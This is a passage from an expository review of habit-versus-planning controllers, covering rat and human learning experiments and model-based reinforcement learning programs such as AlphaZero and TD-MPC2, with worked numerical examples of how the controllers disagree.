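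The difference between schedules is harder for the model to explain. Perez and Dickinson argue that the chance of reward cannot be the main influence on planning, because rats with the same chance per press behaved differently. In their theory, planning depends on how closely the rate of reward follows the rate of pressing. The simulated task has separate trials, so it has no such rates. Reproducing the classic effect also does little to favor one model over another. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* notes that several arbitration models have used it as a key test. One of them, from *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), weighs the time planning takes against its accuracy.

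Arbitration by variance can also put the wrong controller in charge. The cache's variance reflects past experience of pressing, so it stays low when the food becomes repellent. A rat may therefore act on the cached value even when it has enough information to see that pressing is pointless.

### Sixteen bad pellets

Suppose the cached value of pressing is 1. The food has since become worthless, so the true value is 0, and another action is worth 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, each press that delivers the worthless food removes a tenth of the remaining cached value. After n such presses the value is

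0.9ⁿ

This gives a cached value of 0.59 after five presses, 0.35 after ten and 0.206 after 15. The 16th press lowers it to 0.185, below the alternative's value, so an agent that always takes the action with the higher cached value switches. By then it has missed 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 in reward.

The correction takes longer if the agent must press and then enter the magazine. If both actions start with a cached value of 1 and the agent always completes the sequence, the value of pressing after n rounds is 0.9ⁿ × (1 + n/9), because each update moves it toward a magazine value that is still too high. The value of pressing falls below 0.2 only after 29 rounds.

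The agent at least keeps gathering the evidence that corrects its estimate, because it keeps taking the overvalued action. The learner that undervalued the far branch at the fork did not get this kind of corrective evidence.

Under the full-information test, this is an estimation disagreement. Before the correction, the planner would gain 0.2 per press if someone removed the lever. If the learner had the true values, it would recommend the alternative too, and removing the lever would gain the planner nothing. This assumes that the reward for both controllers is the food's current worth, as in the model of Daw and colleagues, where either controller can learn that the food has lost its value by eating it. Drummond and Niv take the same view and write that neither system is "the devil".

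Real rats don't usually need so many bad pellets to stop pressing. Balleine and Dezfouli report that when pressing delivers the devalued food, extensively trained rats stop about as quickly as modestly trained ones. Damage to the planning circuit weakens this tendency to stop, and rats may keep working for food they won't eat. So the planner probably does much of the correcting in a healthy rat. But a learner that estimates reward should eventually stop without the planner's help, so if the damaged rats never stopped, their remaining learner might not be estimating reward at all.

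### Habits formed by repetition alone

Psychologists have long suspected that repeating an action is enough to make it a habit. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that this idea fits badly with the now common view of habits as cached values. If habits form through repetition, whether or not the action was rewarded, they may not require reinforcement learning at all.

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig developed the idea in *Habits without values* (2019). They tested it in a computer simulation, not on living animals, according to the Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). Shenhav summed up the idea's basic implication as "repeating an action will lead you to do that more".

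A simple rule of this kind keeps a habit strength H for each action in each state:

new H(s, a) = old H(s, a) + α × [ taken − old H(s, a) ]

Here "taken" is 1 for the action the agent just performed and 0 for every other action available in that state. The rule contains no reward term. The part in brackets is an action prediction error, the gap between what the agent did and how strongly the habit predicted it.

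A value learner has to experience bad outcomes before it changes, whereas a repeater changes only when something else makes the agent act differently. In the worthless-food example, if pressing has a strength of 1 and the repeater is in control, pressing keeps that strength whether the agent gets 16 bad pellets or 16,000. If the planner takes over and makes the agent choose the alternative, seven such choices reduce the strength of pressing to 0.48 and raise that of the alternative to 0.52. The repeater would then recommend the alternative, even if it were worse.

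The gradual decline in pressing when no food arrives is therefore hard to explain with a repeater alone. This doesn't refute the theory, because a healthy rat also has a planner that can detect the missing food.

### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain, and in some regions its release tracks the reward prediction errors of reinforcement learning. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum. Mice heard a burst of tones and earned a reward by going left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high.

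Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This response shrank as they learned the task. It was smaller when a mouse repeated its last action for the same sound, and larger when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Rewards that were bigger or smaller than expected made no significant difference. These results fit a signal that compares the action taken with the action predicted.

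The researchers then triggered dopamine release in the tail during certain choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the same choice for similar sounds. Releasing dopamine when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and the mice did not come to prefer a place where they received the stimulation. The signal therefore seems to strengthen a link between a sound and an action without acting as a reward.

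Repetition alone could not have taught the mice the task. In a simulation by Greenstreet and colleagues, a value-free controller on its own kept choosing left and right at random, because it had only random choices to repeat. A value learner could learn the task alone, but it learned faster when paired with the value-free controller. In the mice, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum made little difference early on. The effect grew consistently only once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time, and so had good choices to repeat.

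This is strong evidence for a value-free teaching signal, but it does not show what controls the rat's lever pressing. The main experiments include no devaluation test of behaviour. Lesion studies tie habitual lever pressing to the dorsolateral striatum. When Greenstreet and colleagues recorded from the rear of that region, just in front of the tail, they found dopamine responses to reward. They propose that movement-related dopamine elsewhere in the striatum may carry the same action signal, but further experiments would have to confirm this.

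A dopamine signal without reward is not always evidence of a repeater, either. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine in two other regions of the rat brain followed errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. A planner needs to learn which cue follows another to build its model.

### People who repeat their mistakes

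Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, looked for value learning in people and instead found a process that repeats past choices. She analysed seven datasets with 594 participants. In the basic task, people learned which of three keys went with each picture and were told after every press whether it was correct. Each block had two to six pictures. With two, people could remember the answers, but with six they had to rely more on any slower kind of learning.

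Each picture had two wrong keys, so Collins could check whether people avoided the one they had pressed more often. A learner that estimates reward should avoid it, since every failure lowers that key's value. With few pictures, people did avoid their earlier mistakes. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that had sets that large. In two datasets, the errors people made late in learning large sets were ones they had already made more often than pressing the other wrong key.

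The model that fitted best combined a fast but forgetful working memory with a slow process that strengthened the tendency to press the chosen key by the same amount after right and wrong answers. The slow process could not learn the task alone, but memory produced enough correct choices for it to copy. In another simulation, with two options, the slow process came to behave like an ordinary value learner, which could explain why researchers have mistaken one for the other. The same kind of model also fitted best in a version of the task where the feedback was sometimes misleading.

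Collins is cautious about how far the result extends. A model with memory, value learning and habit fitted worse but could still reproduce the pattern of errors, so she doesn't rule out some value learning. People also saw each picture only 10 to 15 times, whereas overtrained rats receive hundreds of rewards.

Later work supports only part of her account. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) examines people who repeatedly chose among four options for 1 to 100 points. In the resulting model, the latest reward replaces the old value of the chosen option, much as it would in working memory, while the values of the other options drift towards an average of recent rewards. Rewards from before the last choice therefore encourage switching, whereas a repeater would encourage making the same choice again. *A single reinforcement learning model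 to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) departs further from her account by trying to explain habit formation within one reinforcement learning model.

### Whether a repeater can have an interest

*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* reviews evidence that habits, once formed, do not depend on goals, even implicit ones. If some habits are pure repetition, the controller behind them has no reward or discount factor, so it has no interest in the sense used here.

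Describing the repeater's objective as predicting the agent's actions accurately does not give it an interest in which action the agent takes. It would predict equally well if the agent always pressed the lever or always took the alternative. A switch to the alternative would cause some errors for a while, so removing the alternative might briefly spare the repeater those errors. But the repeater does not select actions to avoid errors. It strengthens whatever the agent does.

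The full-information test can't be applied to a pure repeater, because the test assumes that each controller has an objective and a repeater has none. Giving the repeater the true values doesn't stop it from recommending the lever, and the planner would still gain 0.2 per press if the lever disappeared, so applying the test mechanically would lead to a false finding of a conflict of interest. The gain is still a good reason for the planner to want the lever gone.

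The useless pressing is still a mistake when judged by the agent's own reward. The repeater copied choices that the agent made because they brought food it wanted, and the arbitration rule kept the repeater in control of behavior after the agent stopped wanting the food.

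## People in the two-step task, and the cost of planning

Lasting habits are hard to train in people, so researchers mostly study the two controllers in people with the two-step task, which needs neither overtraining nor a food that has lost its appeal. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced it in 2011. The task is designed so that the planner and the model-free controller favor different actions on some trials, and a person's next choice then shows which one had more influence.

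In a popular version with a space-travel story, each trial starts with a choice between two spaceships. Ship A flies to a red planet 70 per cent of the time and to a purple one 30 per cent of the time, and ship B does the reverse. The frequent journeys are called common transitions and the others rare transitions. On each planet the player picks one of two aliens, which sometimes gives a piece of treasure. The chances of treasure drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the player has to keep learning.

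Suppose ship A makes a rare trip to the purple planet and the player finds treasure there. The learner raises its cached value for ship A, because choosing A came before the reward. The planner raises its estimate for the purple planet and recommends ship B, which usually goes there. The table shows the calculation for a simpler game with one alien per planet. All estimates start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and the outcome directly updates the ship's cached value.

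| Trip on ship A | Treasure | Cached values of A and B | Planned values of A and B | Recommended next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, to red | yes | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.675, 0.575 | both A |
| Common, to red | no | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.325, 0.425 | both B |
| Rare, to purple | yes | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.575, 0.675 | learner A, planner B |
| Rare, to purple | no | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.425, 0.325 | learner B, planner A |

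These are estimation disagreements. In the standard model of the task, both controllers use the same estimates of each alien's chance of giving a reward, but only the planner combines them with the probabilities of where each ship will go. If the true chances stayed at 0.75 for the purple alien and 0.5 for the red one, a learner that kept trying both ships would also arrive at values of 0.575 for A and 0.675 for B. In the real task, the chances change before the learner can reach those values.

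A pure learner would be more likely to repeat its choice of ship after any reward, and a pure planner only after a reward that followed a common transition. People do something in between. Researchers describe the mixture with a planning weight w between 0 and 1:

value of a ship = w × planned value + (1 − w) × cached value

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, recruited 406 people online and gave about half of them the original task. Their median planning weight was 0.27. In the third row of the table, that weight gives ship A a value of 0.70 and ship B 0.55, so the learner's recommendation, ship A, prevails. Ship B has the higher value only if the weight is above 0.71. Players' weights varied widely, from about 0 in the lowest quarter to 0.66 or more in the highest.

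The statistical evidence for a mixture was also inconclusive. One standard measure of fit favoured the mixture, but another, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favoured a pure learner. Kool and colleagues kept the mixture for consistency with earlier work.

Other experiments suggest that planning draws on limited mental resources. In one that Kool and colleagues describe in their 2018 chapter, people showed almost no sign of planning on trials where they also had to remember two numbers. In another, people relied more on the learner when magnetic stimulation disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that supports deliberate control.

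### Planners with the wrong model

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged the usual reading of these results in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). They found that people who received more detailed instructions planned almost all the time. They also reported that many people misunderstood the task, and showed in simulations that a planner with a mistaken model can look like a mixture of planner and learner.

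One of their simulated planners learned more from outcomes that followed common transitions than from those that followed rare ones. In the simplified game, the planner's preference for ship A over ship B is 0.4 times the difference between the values of the red and purple planets. If the learning rate is 0.6 after a common transition and 0.2 after a rare one, the preference for A after a common trip on ship A is +0.12 with treasure and −0.12 without. After a rare trip it is −0.04 with treasure and +0.04 without. Averaged over the two kinds of trip, reward makes the agent more likely to repeat its choice, which is the usual sign of a model-free controller, even though this agent has no cached values for the ships.

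Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) started people on a variant of the task without explaining its structure. Early choices looked model-free, and experience led only a minority to plan, but explaining the structure then greatly increased planning. This supports the claim that instructions matter. However, misunderstood instructions are unlikely to explain all model-free behaviour, since these people looked model-free before anyone had explained the structure to them. They could still have invented wrong models of their own.

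The dispute matters for anyone who uses the planning weight to measure habit. It matters less for whether people have conflicting goals, because a planner with an inaccurate model of the task and a learner with an outdated cached value are both mistaken about where the reward is.

### What happens when the controllers disagree

Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, separate two kinds of disagreement. Action conflict is present when the controllers favour different ships and absent when they favour the same one. Value conflict measures how far apart the controllers are on the difference in value between the ships:

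value conflict = | (planned A − planned B) − (cached A − cached B) |

In the first row of the table, the planner prefers ship A by 0.10 and the learner prefers it by 0.25, so value conflict is 0.15 and there is no action conflict. In the third row, the planner prefers ship B by 0.10 while the learner still prefers ship A by 0.25, so value conflict rises to 0.35 and there is also action conflict.

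Lei and Solway analysed three datasets from the original task and one from a newer version. In their model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it passes a threshold in favour of one option, and a more distant threshold means a more cautious decision. They expected that, on trials with action conflict, planning would gain influence relative to the learner as value conflict rose, because those are the trials where planning could change the choice.

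They found nearly the opposite. In all three datasets from the original task, the planner's influence fell as value conflict rose, with or without action conflict. In the newer version, it fell clearly only when there was no action conflict. The learner's influence did not change significantly with value conflict. In three of the four datasets, people were also more cautious when value conflict was high, even when both controllers favoured the same ship. Action conflict itself was associated with slightly less caution, though this was clear in only two datasets.

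Lei and Solway could not establish that disagreement between the controllers caused these changes. In the original task, value conflict correlated above 0.9 with the strength of the learner's own preference. A model that used only the differences within each controller gave similar results.

Even if disagreement causes the extra caution, that caution is poor evidence of a conflict of interest. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets different totals will also slow down, without having conflicting wishes about what the total should be.

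### When planning earns more

Kool, Cushman and Gershman simulated agents in the original task with planning weights from 0 to 1 and found that those that planned more collected practically no more treasure. They traced this to five features of the task. The aliens' chances of giving treasure are too similar, differing by about one sixth on average, and they change so slowly that the learner can keep up. Rare transitions often take the planner to the wrong planet. Once there, both controllers choose between the aliens in the same way. Finally, a single win or loss is weak evidence of an alien's true chance of giving treasure.

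Their new version changes all five. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships, and in each pair one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple one. Each planet has a single alien, which gives between −4 and 5 points, and the rewards change faster. A planner that finds a good reward on the red planet can use what it found whichever pair comes next, while the learner has to learn about each pair separately.

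In the simulations, the five changes together made the link between planning and reward about 230 times as strong, though each change made little difference alone. The effect in people was smaller but clear.

| | Original task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Median planning weight | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between planning weight and earnings | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Predicted points per trial with no planning | 0.52 | 0.58 |
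| Predicted points per trial with full planning | 0.525 | 1.25 |

People planned more in the task where planning could more than double their earnings. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and Kool and colleagues acknowledge that reliable journeys or the threat of losing points might have encouraged planning directly.

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, dealt with part of this problem by varying the stakes within a task. On some trials the points were worth five times as much. People planned more on these trials, but only in the version of the task where planning was likely to earn more than the learner would. This is what one would expect if people weigh the benefits of planning against its costs.

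The same researchers later varied the difficulty of planning in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (2018). Some trials had an additional step, a choice between space stations that led to different spaceships. The planets and rewards were the same on both kinds of trial, but planning from the start of a longer trial required searching further ahead. People relied more on the learner when planning was harder, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

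Harder tasks do not always make people plan less. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, gave 24 adults either two or four options at the second step, and made the transitions either fairly reliable (90 to 10) or as unpredictable as possible (50 to 50). People tended to plan more when they had more options, but they fell back on model-free learning when there were many options and the transitions were also unpredictable. More options may increase both the benefit of planning and the effort it takes, so the number of options alone does not predict whether people will plan more.

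### Who bears the cost

Planning takes time and attention that the agent could use for something else. Kool and colleagues treat the cost of planning as the reward the agent gives up by not using them elsewhere. On that view, relying on habit can be sensible even when planning would find a better outcome. Suppose habit leads to an outcome worth 4 and planning would find one worth 5, but the agent could earn 2 elsewhere in the time planning takes. Planning then yields a net 3, so the agent does better to act on habit.

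The agent trades accuracy against the cost of planning within a single objective. If both controllers had the true action values, both would rank the outcome worth 5 highest, and planning would be unnecessary. The agent leaves the error uncorrected because of the cost of planning.

The situation changes if one controller maximises the outcome alone and the other maximises the outcome minus the cost of planning. Suppose planning leads to an outcome of 5 at a cost of 2, while habit leads to an outcome of 4 at no cost. The first controller recommends planning, but the second values planning at only 3 and recommends habit. Giving both controllers the exact gain and cost of planning would not resolve the disagreement. This is a conflict of interest, because each controller would gain 1 by its own measure if the other's preferred option were removed. The conflict arises only because the cost of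 planning exceeds the gain. If the cost were 0.5, the second controller would value planning at 4.5 and also recommend it.

The experiments on stakes and difficulty cannot show which of these arrangements people have. People who limit their planning to serve a single objective should plan less when planning is harder and more when it earns more. So should people with a separate effort-averse controller, if larger rewards can outweigh its aversion. A better test would vary what people could earn with the time and attention they save by not planning. If they avoided planning even when they had no other use for that time and attention, they would seem to dislike effort itself. This would still not prove a conflict, because a dislike of effort could be part of the reward that both controllers share.

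Some evidence also casts doubt on whether planning takes more effort. In a 2023 paper, Feher da Silva and colleagues reported that instructions that led people to plan more accurately reduced their mental effort. They suggest that people may find it easier to plan with a correct model than to manage several strategies.

### Self-control as a choice of how to decide

*Deciding How To Decide* (Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, 2015) extends the cost-benefit account to self-control in general. In one of its examples, people in an experiment keep a hand in painfully cold water. The automatic response is to pull it out. Overriding that response may earn the experimenter's payment, but it occupies attention that could go to something else, even daydreaming or planning lunch. On this account, the apparent fight between two sides of a person is a decision about whether the better outcome justifies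 the resources needed to reach it.

Working out the exact answer every time would defeat the purpose, since it would be another costly calculation. Boureau and colleagues suggest that the brain uses a rough rule instead:

net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

Controllability is how much an agent's choices affect its outcomes, for example how much better the best action is than a random one. Average reward is what the agent usually earns in a given time, which serves as an estimate of the value of doing something else. People should therefore exert less control when careful choice makes little difference or when their time is valuable. The rule also gives a reason why overtraining leads to habits, because planning improves choices less once the cached values are accurate.

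A change in the estimated cost can reverse someone's choice even if the true cost stays the same. Suppose resisting dessert has a benefit of 1 for a dieter. On Monday, the dieter estimates the cost of resisting at 0.5 and resists. On Tuesday, after an unusually rewarding day, the dieter overestimates the cost at 1.5 and gives in. The dieter's objective was the same on both days, although an observer might conclude that a tempted self had won on Tuesday.

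An agent with one objective can also have a reason to avoid the burger restaurant, because overriding a habit takes effort. If the dieter has an outdated habit of ordering burgers, a menu without them saves that effort. This resembles the cost of self-control in menu theory, but it doesn't require a second ranking of the dishes.

This account's weakness is that researchers rarely measure the cost separately. Boureau and colleagues say that the costs and benefits of control are hard to quantify in many experiments on people, and they leave open why either should change as people work at a demanding task. Without such measurements, researchers can explain almost any lapse afterwards by saying that the cost of control must have seemed too high.

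Some automatic responses may also have little to do with saving effort. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* reports that people took longer to respond when more was at stake but were no better at overriding inborn tendencies to act when they expect reward and hold back when they expect punishment.

### Weakness of will without a rival preference

Philosophers have long puzzled over weakness of will, in which someone judges one action to be better, feels free to take it, and deliberately does something else. If people always try to do what they judge best, this should be impossible. Julia Haas offers a solution based on reinforcement learning in *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* (2018).

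Haas describes three systems: a deliberative one that plans, a habitual one that uses cached values, and a hardwired one that produces inborn responses. The system with the best expected accuracy in the situation controls behaviour, even if another system predicts a higher value. This is similar to arbitration by uncertainty. If judgement belongs to the deliberative system, a person can judge one action better while the habitual system selects another.

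In Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, an online discussion among philosophers and psychologists, Haas applies this to an example from Donald Davidson. A man lying in bed realises he has forgotten to brush his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, he would do better to stay in bed, but gets up and brushes them anyway. On Haas's account, brushing has been worthwhile so reliably that the habitual system takes control, even though tonight is an exception.

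This explanation doesn't require a rival preference, since both systems can be estimating the same long-run reward. The example also undermines the idea that habit always favors short-term pleasure, since here habit makes a tired man look after his teeth. Haas expects such lapses to be correctable, so after getting up once or twice and suffering the consequences, the man should learn to stay in bed. An estimation disagreement should be correctable by experience in this way.

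Cost-benefit arbitration explains this case less easily. It can explain why someone doesn't stop to think, but the man in bed has already reached an answer, so he saves no planning by ignoring it. He might still save the effort of resisting the habit. Otherwise, the arbitration rule must give too much weight to habit, as Haas proposes.

Zina Ward objects in the same discussion that Haas's account covers too much. Someone who sets out for a friend's party and absent-mindedly drives to work is also following the habitual system, but is not weak-willed. This is a good objection to the account as a definition, but Haas could perhaps meet it by requiring that the person has the better option in mind when acting, as the man in bed does and the driver does not. This condition concerns awareness, so it does not add a second set of aims.

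Agnes Moors, by contrast, doubts that habits cause much weak-willed behaviour. In her view, a smoker who wants to quit has several goals, such as staying healthy and relieving stress, and a goal-directed process pursues whichever seems most valuable and achievable. The smoker may also be mistaken, for instance by overestimating how bad withdrawal will be. Competing goals do not require competing controllers, because a single planner can give weight to both health and relief and then recommend one action.

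Haas draws a stronger conclusion in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, which argues that nobody can act against their strongest desire at the moment of choice. Once arbitration has picked a system, the agent takes the option that system values most. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "strongest". The arbitration rule compares the systems' accuracy, not the size of their predicted values, so the losing system may have assigned a much higher value to its own option. If "strongest" means whichever desire controls behaviour, the claim is true only by definition.

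## Game-playing and robot programs that both plan and react

Many game-playing and robot programs also have two controllers, and anyone can read their rules in the code. A neural network serves as the model-free controller and recommends an action immediately, while the other controller searches through a model of the world. The network stores what it has learned in its connections instead of a table, so learning about one state also changes its recommendations in similar states.

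### A network that learns from its own search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi. For any position, its network gives each legal move a probability, known as the prior, and predicts the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program then simulates several hundred lines of play. At each position along a line, it picks the move with the highest score:

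score = average value so far + c × prior × √N / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of times the search has tried that move, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c sets how widely the search explores. Moves with a high prior get most of the early visits. As the visits add up, the last term shrinks and the values the search has found count for more.

Suppose there are two moves, A and B, with priors of 0.6 and 0.4, and c is 1. The search tries A first, but lines through B turn out slightly better, with an average value of 0.166 against 0.100. After 800 visits, A has had 200 and B has had 600, and their scores are almost equal:

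A: 0.100 + 0.6 × √800 / 201 = 0.184

B: 0.166 + 0.4 × √800 / 601 = 0.185

The shares of visits, 0.25 and 0.75, become the training target for the network's move probabilities. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(result − predicted value)² − [0.25 × log p(A) + 0.75 × log p(B)]

where p(A) and p(B) are the network's probabilities. The second part is 0.81 at the old prior and falls to its minimum of 0.56 when the network matches the search. If the network learned the target exactly and the average values stayed the same, the next search of this position would give A only about 73 of its 800 visits. The target for A would then drop to 0.09.

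The program uses the disagreement between the network and the search as a correction. The two have the same objective, so there is no dispute to settle, and if the network already chose the best move, the search would not change it. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as expert iteration, in which the network guides the search and then learns from it as an expert.

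AlphaZero's network learns from its search, which acts as the expert, but the search gets its values from the same network. If the network's value for a position is badly wrong, the search can be wrong too, and the network may then learn the mistake. The results of finished games provide an independent check because they enter the training formula directly.

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, runs the same loop with a model it has learned. Its stored search results go out of date as the network improves, so a procedure called reanalyze searches old positions again with the latest network. Such methods usually repeat the search for at least 99 per cent of the training samples at every update. In a program for simulated robots, Wang and colleagues cut this to 0.8 per cent by storing the new results for reuse, and the network learned about as efficiently as before.

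### A value function for a policy that rarely acts

TD-MPC2, a 2024 program for controlling simulated robots, also plans with a learned model, but its network is not trained to copy the planner. At each step, the planner samples many short sequences of actions and predicts the reward each would bring. It shifts its sampling towards the best sequences, repeats this a few times, and then executes only the first action before planning again.

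Because the sequences are short, the planner adds an estimate of the reward that would come after them. This estimate comes from a value function, which predicts the reward the robot would receive if a separate network, the network policy, chose every later action. The network policy suggests some of the planner's sequences, but the planner decides what the robot does. The robot's experience therefore comes from following the planner, while the value function is meant to evaluate the network policy.

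Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this policy mismatch in *TD-M(PC)²*. They compared the values TD-MPC2 predicted with the network policy's returns over 100 episodes. The predictions were 15 per cent too high for a hopping robot with four action dimensions and 231 per cent too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, the error was 746 per cent in a sliding task and 2,159 per cent in a running task.

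They explain that the planner keeps the robot away from the experience that would correct these values. The agent that overvalued a lever for worthless food corrected its estimate by pressing the lever. An agent whose planner finds something better nearby never presses it, so the wrong value remains and can mislead the agent later, in a state from which the planner can't find the better option. Lin and colleagues show this in a world of six states. When the agent starts on the left, the planner always finds the reward of 10, so the agent never visits an overvalued end state. When it starts on the right, the wrong value leads it to that state.

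They also prove an upper limit on how far the planner's performance can exceed the network policy's from one round of training to the next, and infer that a large gap is likely. The proof supports this inference only weakly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a three-step plan, the formula allows the gap to grow about 66-fold in a round, and an upper limit doesn't show that the gap will grow at all.

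The experiments are better evidence. Wang and colleagues found that TD-MPC2's network policy did about as well as its planner in a simple running task, but did poorly with a humanoid or a dog, where the planner still performed well.

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, attribute more of the problem to the search. They argue that it picks out actions whose estimated values are too high, and that training then bases further estimates on those values. They say the planner's actions are missing from the data, whereas Lin and colleagues say the network policy's actions are. Lin and colleagues' description fits TD-MPC2 better because its planner collects the data, though a new planner may still choose actions that older versions did not try.

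The planner can also reduce estimation error. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 greatly underestimated values when trained without its planner, apparently because its training data lacked the actions that lead to high rewards. The planner's exploration helped to correct this.

### Keeping the network close to the planner

Lin and colleagues changed fewer than ten lines of code. Their version still trains the network policy to choose high-value actions, but penalises it for choosing ones the planner would be unlikely to take. This greatly reduced the overestimation. Average return more than doubled across 13 humanoid tasks and rose slightly across seven dog and humanoid tasks from an easier collection. In two tasks, a version that only copied the planner did nearly as well, which suggests that avoiding unfamiliar actions mattered more than pursuing high estimated values.

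Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, treat the existing methods as settings of one dial. They train the network policy to maximise

total reward − λ × distance from the planner's action probabilities

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. At λ = 0, the network ignores the distance, as in TD-MPC2. As λ grows without limit, it only imitates the planner, as in the method of Wang and colleagues.

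| Weight on staying close (λ) | Easier tasks, average return | Humanoid tasks, average return | Balancing task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TD-MPC2) | 886 | 255 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 940 | 532 | 69 |
| 1 | 939 | 723 | 363 |
| 9 | 938 | 744 | 690 |
| Imitation only | 936 | 590 | 87 |

The averages leave out the most extreme runs. Moderate closeness did best for the humanoid, although those results varied widely. In the easier tasks, the value of λ made little difference once it was above 0. Serra-Gomez and colleagues suggest that pure imitation can commit the network too early to a poor way of moving.

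Bringing the network closer to the planner leaves other errors uncorrected. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) adds three changes to Lin and colleagues' method. The program learns values from several rewards at a time, relies less on a plan's final value when its value networks disagree, and gives more weight to copying the planner's actions from successful episodes.

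Average return rose in eight of 13 humanoid tasks and fell in five. It rose from 98 to 387 in the hardest balancing task but fell from 852 to 658 in running. Results differed greatly between training runs. A real robot arm also tried to fit a wrench over a nut of the size used in training. It succeeded in 23 of 31 attempts with the new method and 19 of 31 with the old one. That difference could easily be due to chance, because the experiment tested only one trained policy per method.

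All these fixes assume that the planner is usually worth following. The program in *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests each plan before using it. It simulates the plan and the network's action sequence four times each, and follows the plan only if the plan's average advantage is more than twice the standard deviation of the network's results. If that standard deviation is 0.4, for example, the plan must do better on average by more than 0.8.

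On three tasks that require precise handling of objects, this rule raised the average success rate from 32 to 53 per cent. When Tran and Yu compared the two choices from the same starting points, the plan did better only about a third of the time. The share rose to 42 per cent among the plans with the largest advantage relative to the noise. The rule therefore filters plans, but a plan that passes still has less than an even chance of helping. Repeating a simulation measures the noise in the prediction but cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

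### When better predictions lead to worse plans

Programmers usually train the planner's model to predict what will happen next, but they judge the planner by the reward it earns. In 2020, Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this difference "objective mismatch". Prediction error counts every inaccuracy, but an inaccuracy affects the planner's performance only if it changes which action the planner rates best.

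Suppose two actions have true values of 10 and 9. Using one model, the planner estimates them at 9.4 and 9.6, so each estimate is off by 0.6 and the planner picks the worse action. Using another model, it estimates them at 13 and 12, so each estimate is off by 3, but it picks the better action.

Recent experiments with learned models show the same problem. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) finds that a decision-based measure tracks improvements in planning more closely than prediction error does. Combining saved versions of a model to improve that measure worked better than using the same computing power on a single model. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) instead trains the model to compare the effects of nearby actions, using real outcomes as a reference, which improved planning even with limited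 data.

MuZero avoids part of the mismatch by training its model to predict the rewards, values and move probabilities that its search uses. The model does not have to reconstruct the appearance of the board.

A perfect model would both predict accurately and support good decisions, so objective mismatch is a problem of limited accuracy. A network that can't predict everything accurately may use its capacity on details that never affect a decision. The planner then chooses actions that are worse for its own objective, and these mistakes may continue for as long as the model is used. They are still estimation errors, because the model does not rank actions.

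### One reward in the code, several training aims

In TD-MPC2, the planner and the value function use the same reward and discount factor, but they can disagree even when each is accurate about what it predicts. Suppose a robot can take a risky step or a safe one. After the risky step, the robot could keep its balance and earn 8 if the planner controlled it, but would fall over and earn 3 under the network policy. The safe step earns 5 either way. A value function for the network policy correctly rates the safe step higher, while a planner that looks far enough ahead correctly chooses the risky one.

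These forecasts differ because each assumes that a different controller will act next. The full-information test uses a definition of value that assumes the best possible action at every later step, so the risky step is worth 8 for both and the disagreement disappears.

A penalty for straying from the planner does change what the network maximises. Suppose the planner chooses action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, although B is worth 1 more. Under Serra-Gomez and colleagues' formula, the network's best probabilities are proportional to

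planner's probability × e^(value / λ)

With λ = 1, a network that had the true values would still choose B only 23 per cent of the time, but with λ = 0.1 it would almost always do so.

The test also informs the planner, so this only looks like a conflict of interest. A fully informed planner would switch to B, and the penalty would then pull the network towards B as well. If programmers tied the network to a frozen copy of the old planner, the pull towards A would never end, and the disagreement would become a lasting conflict. Storing old plans has a similar but milder effect, which Serra-Gomez and colleagues reduce by training another network to track the planner.

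Two networks can also share a single training formula and still recommend different actions. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, train a full policy and a simpler one together to maximise

reward − λ × [complexity of the simple policy + distance of the full policy from it]

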